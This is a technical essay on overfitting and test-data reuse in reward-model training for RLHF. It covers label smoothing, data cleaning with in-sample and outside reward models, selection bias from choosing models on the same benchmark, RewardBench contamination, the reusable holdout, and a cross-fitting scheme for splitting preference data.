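With $\beta=0.7$, a label of 1 becomes 0.51 if the model assigns the recorded winner a probability of 30%, and 0.965 if the probability is 95%.

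They argue that this reduces overfitting because it affects rare and common comparisons differently. Take three answers with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it does, ordinary training raises its score above the first answer's without limit, because no other comparison contradicts the result. A policy trained on these scores then learns to give a bad answer.

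With smoothing, the single comparison barely changes the scores on each pass, so the prediction stays near 0.5 and the label drifts there before the model fits it. The 1,000 comparisons change the scores quickly, so the model learns the observed win rate while those labels have hardly moved. The method can use in-sample predictions because it softens the labels on rarely compared pairs before the model memorises them.

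The argument is sound for random errors, provided that training stops early enough. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the process runs indefinitely, every label ends at 0.5 and the model scores both responses in each pair equally. Their accuracy guarantee also requires $\beta$ times the number of passes to stay far below 1. The value of 0.7 that they used for language models breaks this condition after one pass, so the guarantee doesn't explain their language model results.

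The results are favourable. For reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, test loss began to rise after one or two passes of ordinary training but kept falling with smoothing. Because a bad label update can do harm, Zhu and colleagues returned to the best checkpoint after each pass, choosing it on a validation set separate from the test set. But they generated the labels from a larger reward model's scores, so the errors were random by design. They acknowledge that bias may also contribute to overfitting, but this experiment could not test how smoothing affects bias. Most real comparisons appear only once, so in practice "rare" has to mean unlike the other comparisons. Smoothing could weaken a correct label on an unusual prompt as easily as a wrong one.

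More recent methods apply the idea to DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that estimates each label's chance of being wrong, ignores the comparison when that chance is 50%, and can train towards the other answer when it is higher. The method in *PLC-DPO* (2026) delays its corrections, making only 1.9% of the total in the first fifth of training. With 20% of the labels deliberately flipped, it gave the flipped ones an average 47% chance of being wrong and the others 20%. It rated a flipped label as more likely to be wrong than an untouched one 73% of the time, so it could still detect many of the errors from the data it was trained on.

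In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a policy trained with ordinary DPO won 45.9% of comparisons against a policy trained on clean labels when 10% of its labels were flipped, and 34.5% when 30% were flipped. The corrected policy beat the clean-label policy at every flip rate. The correction must therefore do more than repair the flips, since a perfect repair would only restore the clean labels. If the flips were random, as is usual in such tests, they were also the easy case, because random flips are unrelated to any bias the model has learned.

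### Reward models from outside

Scoring the labels with reward models trained on other data avoids memorisation altogether. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods by training policies on the cleaned data. One method averages eight reward models trained on the same dataset and changes the labels with the lowest preference strength. Another flags a label if most of six public reward models contradict it. A further reward model, which took no part in the cleaning, scored the policies' answers:

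| Dataset | No cleaning | Own models, drop | Own models, flip | Outside models, drop | Outside models, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Dropping comparisons flagged by outside models did best on all four datasets. Dropping those flagged by models trained on the same dataset brought only small gains, even though Yeh and Li tried dropping 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best setting. On Anthropic-HH, the score varied between 5.93 and 6.33 across those settings, a wider range than the gain.

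Factors other than independence could also explain the result. The outside models came from the top of a public leaderboard, so they may have been better, or may have shared preferences with the model that scored the answers. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, the in-sample method was slightly ahead on UltraFeedback.

Flipping did worse than dropping in seven of the eight pairs. The arithmetic above predicts this if fewer than half of the flagged labels were wrong, but Yeh and Li could not measure that share. They read 50 flagged comparisons from HelpSteer2 and found that many had a vague prompt with no good answer, a problem that flipping the label cannot fix.

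Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined several kinds of checks to reduce 40 million comparisons to 26 million. In the first stage, they repeated the same steps eight times. They trained a reward model on comparisons labelled by language models, picked the checkpoint that agreed best with a human-verified set, and looked for new comparisons similar to the ones it got wrong. Language models then labelled these new comparisons, with human-verified examples in the prompt. The human-verified set therefore influenced the checkpoint, the choice of new data and the new labels, so accuracy on it no longer measures performance on new data. Liu and colleagues reported results on seven outside benchmarks instead.

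In the second stage, they applied the best reward model to comparisons not used in the first. If it gave the recorded winner more than a 50% chance, the comparison needed no new label. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified comparisons, also checked the labels. Neither model had trained on the labels it was checking, apart from any duplicates among the more than 40 public sources. A bias shared by both models could still leave wrong labels uncorrected.

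In a test of one round of the first stage, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Liu and colleagues also flipped the labels on some of the 14 million discarded comparisons and added them back, which raised their best model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Yeh and Li found the opposite. Perhaps most of the labels that failed the Skywork checks were wrong.

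### Keeping the comparisons with the largest gaps

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on all of their data, scored the same comparisons with it, and kept those with the largest gap between the two answers' scores. They used the absolute gap, which is the same whichever answer was labelled better. A comparison with a wrong label can therefore be kept if the model has memorised that label and produces a large gap.

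In this case, larger in-sample gaps did go with better labels. Among 512 training comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the labels in the fifth with the largest gaps and fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. But the new reward models were no more accurate than models trained on random selections of the same size. They scored higher only on "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the model assigns to the recorded winner. This figure can rise with the size of the gaps even if accuracy stays the same. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 59% if all its gaps are 1 point and 68% if they are all 3 points. Training on comparisons with large gaps is likely to produce a model with large gaps.

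The policies are better evidence. With Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 89.8% of the time after selection, compared with 80.1% using all the data. Lin and colleagues used this same win rate to pick the best of several selection sizes, but with 512 test prompts, picking that way would probably raise the rate by only about 2 points.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports gains from favouring difficult comparisons instead. Small reward gaps may indicate useful, subtle comparisons in a clean dataset but wrong labels in a noisy one, so neither rule necessarily works for every dataset.

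### Filtering the test data

A team that cleans its data before setting aside a test set also cleans the test set. In the example with random errors, the out-of-fold model agrees with 740 of the 1,000 labels, so its measured accuracy is 74%. This is below its true accuracy of 80% because some of the labels it contradicts are wrong. If the team drops every comparison the model contradicts, its measured accuracy on the rest is 100%, however good the model is.

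Having people relabel the test comparisons is a fair way to correct the labels, unless they relabel only the flagged ones. Even if they relabeled those without mistakes, measured accuracy would be 82%, because the 20 wrong labels that the model agrees with would remain.

The main studies avoided this error. Lin and colleagues drew 1,000 test comparisons at random, Northcutt and colleagues left their test set unaltered, and Yeh and Li judged newly written answers. Wang and colleagues came closest to filtering, but they openly reported accuracy on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels, and on only those comparisons where the two agreed. The last set is easier because it leaves out doubtful cases.

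The ordinary reward model did best on the original labels, while the models trained on cleaned labels performed more consistently across all three sets. Wang and colleagues concluded that the ordinary model had overfitted the noise. But random errors in the training labels cannot help a model predict random errors in other labels. If the ordinary model predicted the held-out labels better, it had learned something that the labellers do consistently, and cleaning removed part of it. That could be a bias worth removing or a real preference that GPT-4's judgments do not reflect. Most of the difference between the models came from validation comparisons with ambiguous or suspect labels, so new human labels for those comparisons would help settle the question.

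## Choosing reward models and settings on reused test data

A team that uses its test comparisons to choose a reward model is fitting to them, even if it keeps them out of training, calibration and cleaning. Suppose it tests 20 versions of a reward model and keeps the most accurate. The test labels then determine which version it keeps, much as the scans in the neuroscience studies determined which voxels the researchers reported. That version is probably one of the better ones, but its score also reflects good luck with these particular labels, which won't carry over to new ones.

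### How much luck adds to the winner's score

Take 20 worthless scorers that rank answers at random, and test each on 100 comparisons. Each has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent normal values lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best scorer will appear to be right about 59% of the time. More generally, if $K$ candidates all have true accuracy $p$ and make independent errors on $n$ comparisons, the winner's measured accuracy is too high by about

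$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average of the highest of $K$ standard normal values. For worthless scorers ($p=0.5$), this gives the following excess in percentage points:

| Candidates | 100 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

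The excess shrinks with the square root of the test size, so halving the excess takes four times as many comparisons. It grows much more slowly with the number of candidates, and going from 20 candidates to 1,000 less than doubles it.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulates two equally good AI systems, one of which had been tried in more variants. Scoring a system's best variant on the same data used to pick it overstated the score by 1.5 points with 3 variants and 4.0 points with 50, so the system with more variants looked better. The ratio between the two overstatements is what the formula predicts. Repeatedly splitting the data, with one part used to pick the variant and another to score it, removed nearly all of the bias.

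Real candidates differ in quality, so selection also tends to pick a better-than-average model. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that separates this real gain from luck. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' measured accuracies, and $h^2$ the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The winner's measured accuracy is then $\kappa_K\sigma$ above the average candidate's, of which $h^2\kappa_K\sigma$ is real and the rest is luck. Suppose 20 reward models have true accuracies averaging 74% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the team tests them on 1,000 comparisons. The winner will score about 3.2 points above the average, but only 1.1 points of that are real. Picking it is still a good decision, but the team should not publish its score of 77.2%, because its accuracy on new comparisons will be about 75.1%.

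*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the error in the winner's estimate from regret, which is how much worse the winner is than the truly best option. With the 20 worthless scorers, the estimate is off by 9 points but the regret is zero, since no other choice would have been better. New test data can correct the estimate after the choice, but can improve the choice only if the team is willing to choose again. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found the same limit for language model leaderboards, where correcting the scores reduced the inflation but nearly tied models remained hard to rank.

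Many teams instead test one change at a time and keep it if the score rises. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 1 point, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 1 point. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain will average about 0.5 points. A team that tries many harmful changes will therefore keep some of them.

### When the reward model reports the score of its own pick

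Best-of-N selects among answers instead of models. A team that reports the reward model's average score for the chosen answers as a measure of quality is double dipping, because it uses the same scores to choose the answers and to evaluate them.

Suppose the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors are independent of quality and have the same standard deviation. With 16 answers, the highest-scoring one has a score 2.5 above average, but its true quality is only 1.25 above average. With 100 answers, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8. Half of the apparent gain is error, regardless of the number of answers.

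More answers always help in this example, but in other cases they can do harm. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models best-of-N as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. If both kinds of score follow normal distributions, wrong answers can come out on top when their scores vary more. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 67% of the time. But the top score averages about 3.2 among 50 correct answers and 4.5 among 50 wrong ones. As the number of answers grows, the reward model picks a wrong one more often.

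*Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of true human preferences. That model labelled comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on them. As best-of-N chose from more answers, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores for the same answers levelled off and then fell.

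Scoring an answer again with the same reward model repeats the same error, whereas a second scan of the same voxels has new noise. The check therefore has to come from people or a different reward model. Lambert describes how Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The gap between the two scores shows how far the policy has exploited errors specific to one half of the data. It does not reveal errors that both reward models share, such as a preference for long answers.

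### Choosing an AI judge by four different rules

Lyu and Thompson tested selection on real AI judges, using the 32 that had rated nearly all of their workplace responses. They randomly split the 515 test tasks in half 1,000 times, chose a judge on one half and evaluated it on the other. They compared four rules for choosing. Pair accuracy here means how often a judge puts two responses to the same task in the same order as the workers did, with ties counting as half. The figures are averages on the half not used for choosing:

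| Rule for choosing the judge | Error in acceptance rate (points) | Middle 95% of splits | Error in average rating | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pair accuracy | 10.5 | 7.7–24.1 | 0.66 | 65.7% |
| Smallest error in acceptance rate | 5.8 | 3.6–8.3 | 0.53 | 63.9% |
| Smallest error in average rating | 17.3 | 14.4–19.9 | 0.12 | 54.6% |
| Highest pair accuracy among judges within 5 points of the workers' acceptance rate | 5.8 | 3.6–8.3 | 0.53 | 63.9% |

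The last rule gave the same results as the second because in 72% of splits no judge came within 5 points, and the rule then fell back on the smallest error.

The measure used to choose a judge mattered far more here than luck did. Choosing by acceptance rate picked the same judge in 99% of splits, and choosing by average rating picked the same one every time. If one judge always wins, its average error across splits is the same on both halves, so selection does not make it look better than it is. Selection inflates scores when candidates are close enough for luck to decide between them, and these judges evidently were not, at least by those two measures.

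Lyu and Thompson caution that they had already inspected every judge on this test set. The results therefore apply only to choosing among judges they had already seen, and don't show how the rules would perform on a new benchmark. Splitting the 515 tasks again cannot undo anything they had learned from the full set.

Lyu and Thompson did check one of their findings on fresh data. On the test set, a fine-tuned judge had ordered responses better when it saw several at once, along with rated examples, but its averages had matched the workers' less well. They wrote down the expected directions and minimum sizes of these effects, then repeated the comparison on other tasks rated by other workers. All three effects had the predicted direction and at least the minimum size, but were smaller than on the test set. The correlation with individual ratings rose by 0.033, compared with 0.049 on the test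 set. The correlation with average ratings fell by 0.112 instead of 0.119 for tasks, and by 0.108 instead of 0.167 for occupations. Selection would produce this kind of shrinkage, but the uncertainty is large enough that chance could also explain it.

### RewardBench prompts in a training set

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used public test of reward models. In October 2024, a 27-billion-parameter reward model from *Skywork-Reward* (2024) led its leaderboard with a score of 93.8. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had trained the model on about 80,000 comparisons from public sources. The RewardBench team told them, while they were writing their paper, that about 5,000 of their training prompts might also be in the benchmark.

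Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. In the Magpie method, the model receives only the opening of a user's turn and generates the prompt itself. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them. Nobody had copied test data on purpose, and the cause remains unclear.

The RewardBench maintainers supplied a script that looks for runs of 7 to 13 words shared between training and test prompts. It flagged 5,402 training prompts, which matched 673 benchmark prompts. Liu and colleagues removed the flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra, which left about 77,000 comparisons, and retrained both their reward models with the same settings.

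| RewardBench category | 8B, original | 8B, retrained | 27B, original | 27B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

The average scores rose after the overlap was removed, though they should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with the benchmark's. The retraining also used a small validation set to decide when to stop, which could have raised the scores. With about 3,000 test pairs, sampling noise alone is around half a point, so the safest reading is that the overlap made no clear difference.

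This is less surprising because the leak was mostly of prompts, which usually does less harm than a leak of labels. Magpie's answers came from Llama models, and another reward model, ArmoRM, chose the better and worse ones, so the Skywork models were trained on the shared prompts with different answers and labels from those in the benchmark. A larger public dataset, Preference 700K, had 15,349 matching prompts, yet the reward models that Liu and colleagues trained on it scored only 86.9 and 88.1.

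Using RewardBench to make decisions may have been a more serious form of reuse than the overlap that drew attention. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores, and five scored within half a point of each other. Those differences could easily be luck, but this did little harm because the winner was the standard Bradley-Terry loss. After the release, they filtered the training data further, which raised the 27B model's score to 96.8. They did not release that version, partly because they could not tell whether the high scores reflected overfitting or a better training signal.

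*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training. Either overfitting to the benchmark or a benchmark that measures the wrong skills could explain this correlation.

### A second benchmark with unseen prompts

Some of the same researchers built a replacement, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). About 70% of its prompts come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers checked all the prompts against 20 widely used evaluations of language models and made sure that none overlapped, because a benchmark can appear to predict performance on those evaluations simply by sharing questions with them. From a pool of about 3,000 prompts they kept 1,865, covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and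 questions with several equally good answers.

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original RewardBench, but this drop does not measure how much they had overfitted. In most of the new benchmark, a reward model must pick one correct answer out of four instead of two, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. A model that beats any one wrong answer 94% of the time would beat three of them about 83% of the time if its errors were independent. The format alone could account for about half of the drop, and harder prompts may account for much of the rest.

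The original 27B Skywork model scored 75.8, and the version retrained without the overlapping prompts scored 75.3. This small difference disappeared on prompts that were in neither model's training data, which supports the view that the overlap hardly mattered.

Malik and colleagues did find a hint of overfitting elsewhere. They trained 120 reward models without tuning them to either benchmark, and these models' scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed closely. Scores for other developers' models agreed less well. Malik and colleagues suggest that those developers may have optimised for the original RewardBench, but the developers' models also differ more in design, which could have the same effect.

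The new benchmark does predict some practical results. Across 113 reward models, its score correlated at 0.87 with performance in choosing the best of 16 answers. Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models in reinforcement learning and found that the score identified weak ones but did not separate decent from good. Some high-scoring reward models trained poor policies because they came from a different family of language models than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts. The researchers advise against simply taking the top model from the leaderboard.

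Once people use unseen prompts to choose models or settings, those prompts no longer serve as unseen test data. For each combination of base model and data, Malik and colleagues report the best of several training runs, judged by RewardBench 2 score. With about seven runs per combination, luck could raise the best score by up to about 1.7 points if the runs were equally good and their errors independent. Luck could also affect their finding that training for two epochs can help, since that finding relies partly on how many of the best-scoring runs used two epochs.

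*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used part of the benchmark for development. It set aside 100 cases from each of five categories to improve its judge's instructions and tested on the remaining 1,263. This removed the largest share of test cases from the smallest category, precise instructions, leaving only 60 of 160. An accuracy of 40% on those 60 cases has a standard error of about 6 points.

### Separate data for each decision

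A method for reducing reward-model bias goes further in separating jobs. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, start with a finished reward model and change only the weights $w$ of its last layer. (This is a different group from the Skywork team, but it uses the cleaned Skywork comparisons.) For each of seven attributes, including length, confidence and flattery, the method finds a direction $C$ in which the model's internal features change as the attribute increases. It then weakens the score's dependence on that direction:

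$$w' = w-\lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

With $\lambda=0$ nothing changes, and with $\lambda=1$ the score no longer depends on that direction at all.

The method uses different data for each decision. Of 77,004 comparisons, the researchers removed 10,154 that shared a prompt or a run of 13 words with the benchmarks they planned to use. They learned the directions from 53,678 of the remaining 66,850 and used the other 13,172 to choose $\lambda$ for each attribute, picking the value that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on those 13,172 by more than a fixed amount. Then, for each benchmark, the method used the answers and their scores, but not the labels, to select which attributes to correct.

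The table gives average accuracy over five reward models. The comparison method, RRM, trains the reward model further on additional pairs.

| Benchmark | Original | RRM | BiasReducer, one attribute | BiasReducer, several attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

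The gains of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points are unlikely to come from double dipping. The method used the benchmark answers before the test, but not their labels, so it could not fit noise in the labels. In 97% of trials, 200 answers per subset led to the same choice of attributes as the full set, so a team could choose the attributes on a small separate sample.

The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation than reusing test data. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, and RM-Bench's hard pairs favour the plainer one, so neither test can show whether the correction went too far. The accuracy allowance offers some protection, but only if the reward model had not already trained on those public comparisons, since its accuracy on them would then be in-sample.

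Newly written answers provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained two policies against one of the reward models, with and without the correction, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the policies' answers from 1 to 10. For Qwen3-4B, the correction raised the rating from 4.29 to 4.53 and cut the average length from 331 words to 285. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rating stayed about the same (4.02 and 4.01) and the answers became 27 words shorter.

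Other settings need the same care as $\lambda$, including the number of internal features the method keeps active when it represents an answer. Halving this number cut the gain on Arena-StyleConflict from 18.0 points to 7.4. Anyone who tuned it on benchmark accuracy would still be fitting to the test.

### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

Choosing on test data is not always as damaging as in the example of the 20 worthless scorers. Researchers competed for years on the same public image classification tests without making the results meaningless. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and the better models' leads generally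 grew. If researchers had been fitting to the old tests, the latest models should have lost most of their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) covers more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data throughout the contest, while a hidden part decides the final ranking. The two sets of scores agreed well in most competitions, despite many submissions. For language models, Miller and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and found no sign that years of reuse had caused overfitting to the original.

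Part of the explanation is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. The formula for the winner's excess assumes independent errors. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.75, their scores tend to be too high or too low together, and the excess is half as large. Mania and colleagues (2019) gave this explanation for the image results. It should also apply to reward models that share a base model and training data, although this is an inference from the arithmetic, which they did not measure.

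The image results are less reassuring for reward models because reward models are tested on fewer examples. ImageNet researchers usually compare models on 50,000 images. If 1,000 independent candidates all had a true accuracy of 75%, the best would score only 0.6 points above that by luck on 50,000 images, compared with 2.6 points on a test the size of RewardBench. RewardBench 2 also changed the prompts, the format and the skills all at once, unlike the rebuilt tests of Recht and colleagues, so we can't tell from its lower scores how much developers had overfitted to the first version.

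### The reusable holdout

A team that wants to keep using the same test data can limit what it learns each time. Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a method for this in *The Reusable Holdout* and showed how an ordinary held-out set can fail. They generated 10,000 features unrelated to the labels. An analyst keeps each feature whose correlation with the labels exceeds a small threshold in both the training and held-out data, and has the same direction in both. With 10,000 items in each set, about 500 features pass by chance. A classifier that combines them is right about 63% of the time on the held-out data, but only 50% of the time on new data.

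Their method puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. Applied to reward models, it would work like this:

1. The team asks for the accuracy of a reward model. The program computes it on a development set, which the team can examine freely, and on the held-out set.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, the program returns only the development figure.
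3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out figure with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise prevents any single held-out item from having much effect on the answers, so the team's later choices depend very little on chance variation in individual labels. This limits the self-influence in Efron's formula, but over a series of decisions instead of a single fit.

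The guarantee is a theorem. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the true value, even if the team bases each question on all the earlier answers. Leaving out a constant and a smaller logarithmic factor, the held-out set must contain about

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)\,\sqrt{B}}{\tau^2}$$

items, where $m$ is the number of questions and $B$ is the budget. The number of questions appears only inside a logarithm, so asking ten times as many adds little to the required size.

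Greater precision requires many more comparisons. For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10 and a 5% risk of failure, the expression gives about 12,500 comparisons if the answers may be off by 5 points, and about 313,000 if they may be off by only 1. Developers often compare reward models that differ by a point or less, and RewardBench 2, with 1,865 prompts, is too small for the guarantee to cover such differences, which matter most to these developers. The theorem covers the worst case, in which the team's questions are as damaging as possible, and the method may work well with fewer comparisons.

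The method also works poorly if the team uses the reward model's training comparisons as the development set. Suppose the reward model scores 98% on comparisons it has memorised and 74% on the held-out ones. The gap between the two scores then exceeds the threshold on every question, and a budget of 10 runs out after about ten questions. The development set has to contain only comparisons the reward model did not train on, so the team needs a third set of labels to benefit from the method.

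## Dividing preference data among training, correction and testing

Few teams have the hundreds of thousands of spare comparisons that a reusable holdout can require. Most have a fixed stock to divide among training, correction and testing. The procedure proposed below divides a stock of 50,000. It combines methods from statistics, econometrics and the evaluation of AI judges, and apparently nobody has tested all of it on a reward model.

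Teams commonly use a simpler two-way split. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), for example, trained reward models on 90% of a Skywork preference dataset and used the other 10% to check them during training. If a team also uses that 10% to calibrate the model or decide when to stop training, it has no unused comparisons left to produce the test result it publishes.

### A worked allocation

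1. Group related comparisons and assign whole groups at random. Set aside 5,000 comparisons and divide the other 45,000 into five folds of 9,000.
2. For each fold, train a reward model on the other four folds, which hold 36,000 comparisons.
3. Use each of these fold models to score both answers in every comparison of the fold it has not seen. This gives out-of-fold scores for all 45,000.
4. Fit calibration and any other corrections to the out-of-fold scores and the human labels.
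5. Train the final reward model on all 45,000 comparisons and apply the corrections to its scores.
6. Test the corrected final model once on the 5,000 and publish the result.

If the final model is right 75% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25/5{,}000}$, or 0.6 percentage points. Testing on 10,000 comparisons instead would only reduce this to 0.4 points. The difference in accuracy between two models is easier to measure, because it depends only on the comparisons where they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the 5,000, its standard error is about 0.45 points. Calibration is harder to check. If the team sorts the 5,000 comparisons by predicted probability into ten groups of 500, the observed preference rate in each group has a standard error of up to about 2 points.

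In step 3, the same fold model has to score both answers in a comparison. Reward scores have no fixed zero, so the difference between scores from two fold models is meaningless. A length curve fitted to raw scores from all five models would also reflect the arbitrary differences between them, unless the team first subtracts each prompt's average score. The spread of the scores may differ too, which the team can check by fitting the calibration slope separately for each fold.

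Step 4 should use the original labels, even if the team has cleaned its training labels. Calibrating to cleaned labels would make the model look more reliable than it is, as filtering a test set does.

Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch can help, so a team has reason to try several lengths of training. It should choose the number of epochs and the learning rate within each set of 36,000 comparisons, for example by training on 32,400, checking on the other 3,600, and then retraining on all 36,000. If it instead picks the settings that do best on the out-of-fold comparisons, it has used those comparisons to choose the models that score them.

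### What has to stay in the same fold

All comparisons of answers to the same prompt belong in the same fold, along with comparisons that use reworded versions of the prompt or lightly edited versions of the answers. If the team instead assigns each comparison to one of five folds at random, two near-duplicates will land in different folds 80% of the time. The model that scores one will then have trained on the other, so its score won't be truly out-of-fold.

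*PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed rules for assigning data to folds. (This is a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who worked on length bias.) The data are recordings of robots attempting tasks. Every segment of a recording goes into the same fold, together with derived copies and attempts from related starting positions. A recording keeps its fold when new data arrive. A team collecting preference data can get the same result by computing the fold from the prompt's text with a fixed formula, which puts new comparisons on an old prompt in the same fold as the earlier ones.

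Overlap can also occur between stages of training. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) kept the prompts for reinforcement learning separate from those used earlier to train the policy on example answers. It also removed test examples that overlapped with the reward model's training data.

Whether to keep all of an annotator's labels in the same split depends on whose preferences the published accuracy is meant to cover. If the same annotators will label all future data, a model may legitimately learn their habits. If the accuracy is meant to apply to people in general, the test labels need to come from people who labelled none of the training data. This matters most when annotators write their own prompts, because a model might then recognise an annotator by topic or style.

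Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, measured how results change when the same person no longer supplies both the input and the target. They predicted the average score reviewers gave research papers, using an AI model's assessments plus human judgments on a few aspects, such as originality. An AI model had extracted the human judgments from the reviews that came with the scores. Adding human judgments on two of the ten aspects closed 92% to 96% of the gap between using the AI assessments alone and adding human judgments on all ten. When the judgments came from one reviewer and the target from the others, two aspects closed 86% to 94%. Putting different papers in different folds could not have removed the dependence between judgments and scores, because both came from the same paper.

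Grouping by prompt and annotator at once is often impossible. If annotators share prompts, linking all comparisons that have a prompt or an annotator in common can put the whole dataset in one group. A team could instead divide the prompts into five groups and the annotators into five groups, and score each of the 25 combinations with a model trained without that prompt group or that annotator group. This requires training 25 models, each on only 64% of the data. A compromise that takes less compute is to group the folds by prompt and reserve some annotators for the final test.

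A reward model can also learn to recognise and favour the style of a source model, meaning a language model that wrote some of the answers. This bias will raise the reward model's score on a test that uses answers from the same source models. With only three or four source models, the team cannot make five folds that share no source model, but it can keep one source model's answers for the final test.

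### Corrections that need a second split

As with AI judges, a correction fitted to all 45,000 out-of-fold scores still depends on each comparison's own label. This has little effect on a two-parameter calibrator but can have a large effect on a neural network that takes the answers as input.

The solution is to fit the correction without using the fold it will be applied to. To correct fold 1, the team uses only folds 2 to 5. It trains a reward model on three of them, scores the fourth, and rotates until all 36,000 comparisons in the four folds have scores from models trained on neither those comparisons nor fold 1. It fits the correction to these scores. It then trains a reward model on all of folds 2 to 5, scores fold 1 with it, and applies the correction to those scores.

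Doing this for every fold requires only ten inner models, not 20, because each can be used twice. For example, a model trained without folds 1 and 2 can score fold 2 when the team is correcting fold 1, and fold 1 when it is correcting fold 2.

Label cleaning also belongs inside this second split. If a team first cleans all 45,000 labels using ordinary out-of-fold scores, a label in fold 1 helps train the model that cleans fold 2, and the cleaned labels in fold 2 then help train the model that scores fold 1. The fold 1 label can thus indirectly influence its own score. The effect is probably small, but nobody seems to have measured it for reward models.

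Tan and colleagues used a double scheme of this kind, with five inner folds inside each of five outer training sets. They wanted to decide, for each paper, which aspects a human should judge. Their first model predicts the review score $Y$, and a second learns how valuable each aspect is from the quantity

$$2Y\hat m-\hat m^2$$

where $\hat m$ is the first model's prediction. If $\hat m$ is accurate and comes from other data, this averages to the square of the true expected score, and any error in $\hat m$ enters only as a square. If the first model has memorised the scores, then $\hat m=Y$ and the quantity becomes $Y^2$, which is too large on average by the variance of the noise. An aspect would then look valuable merely because it helped the model to memorise.

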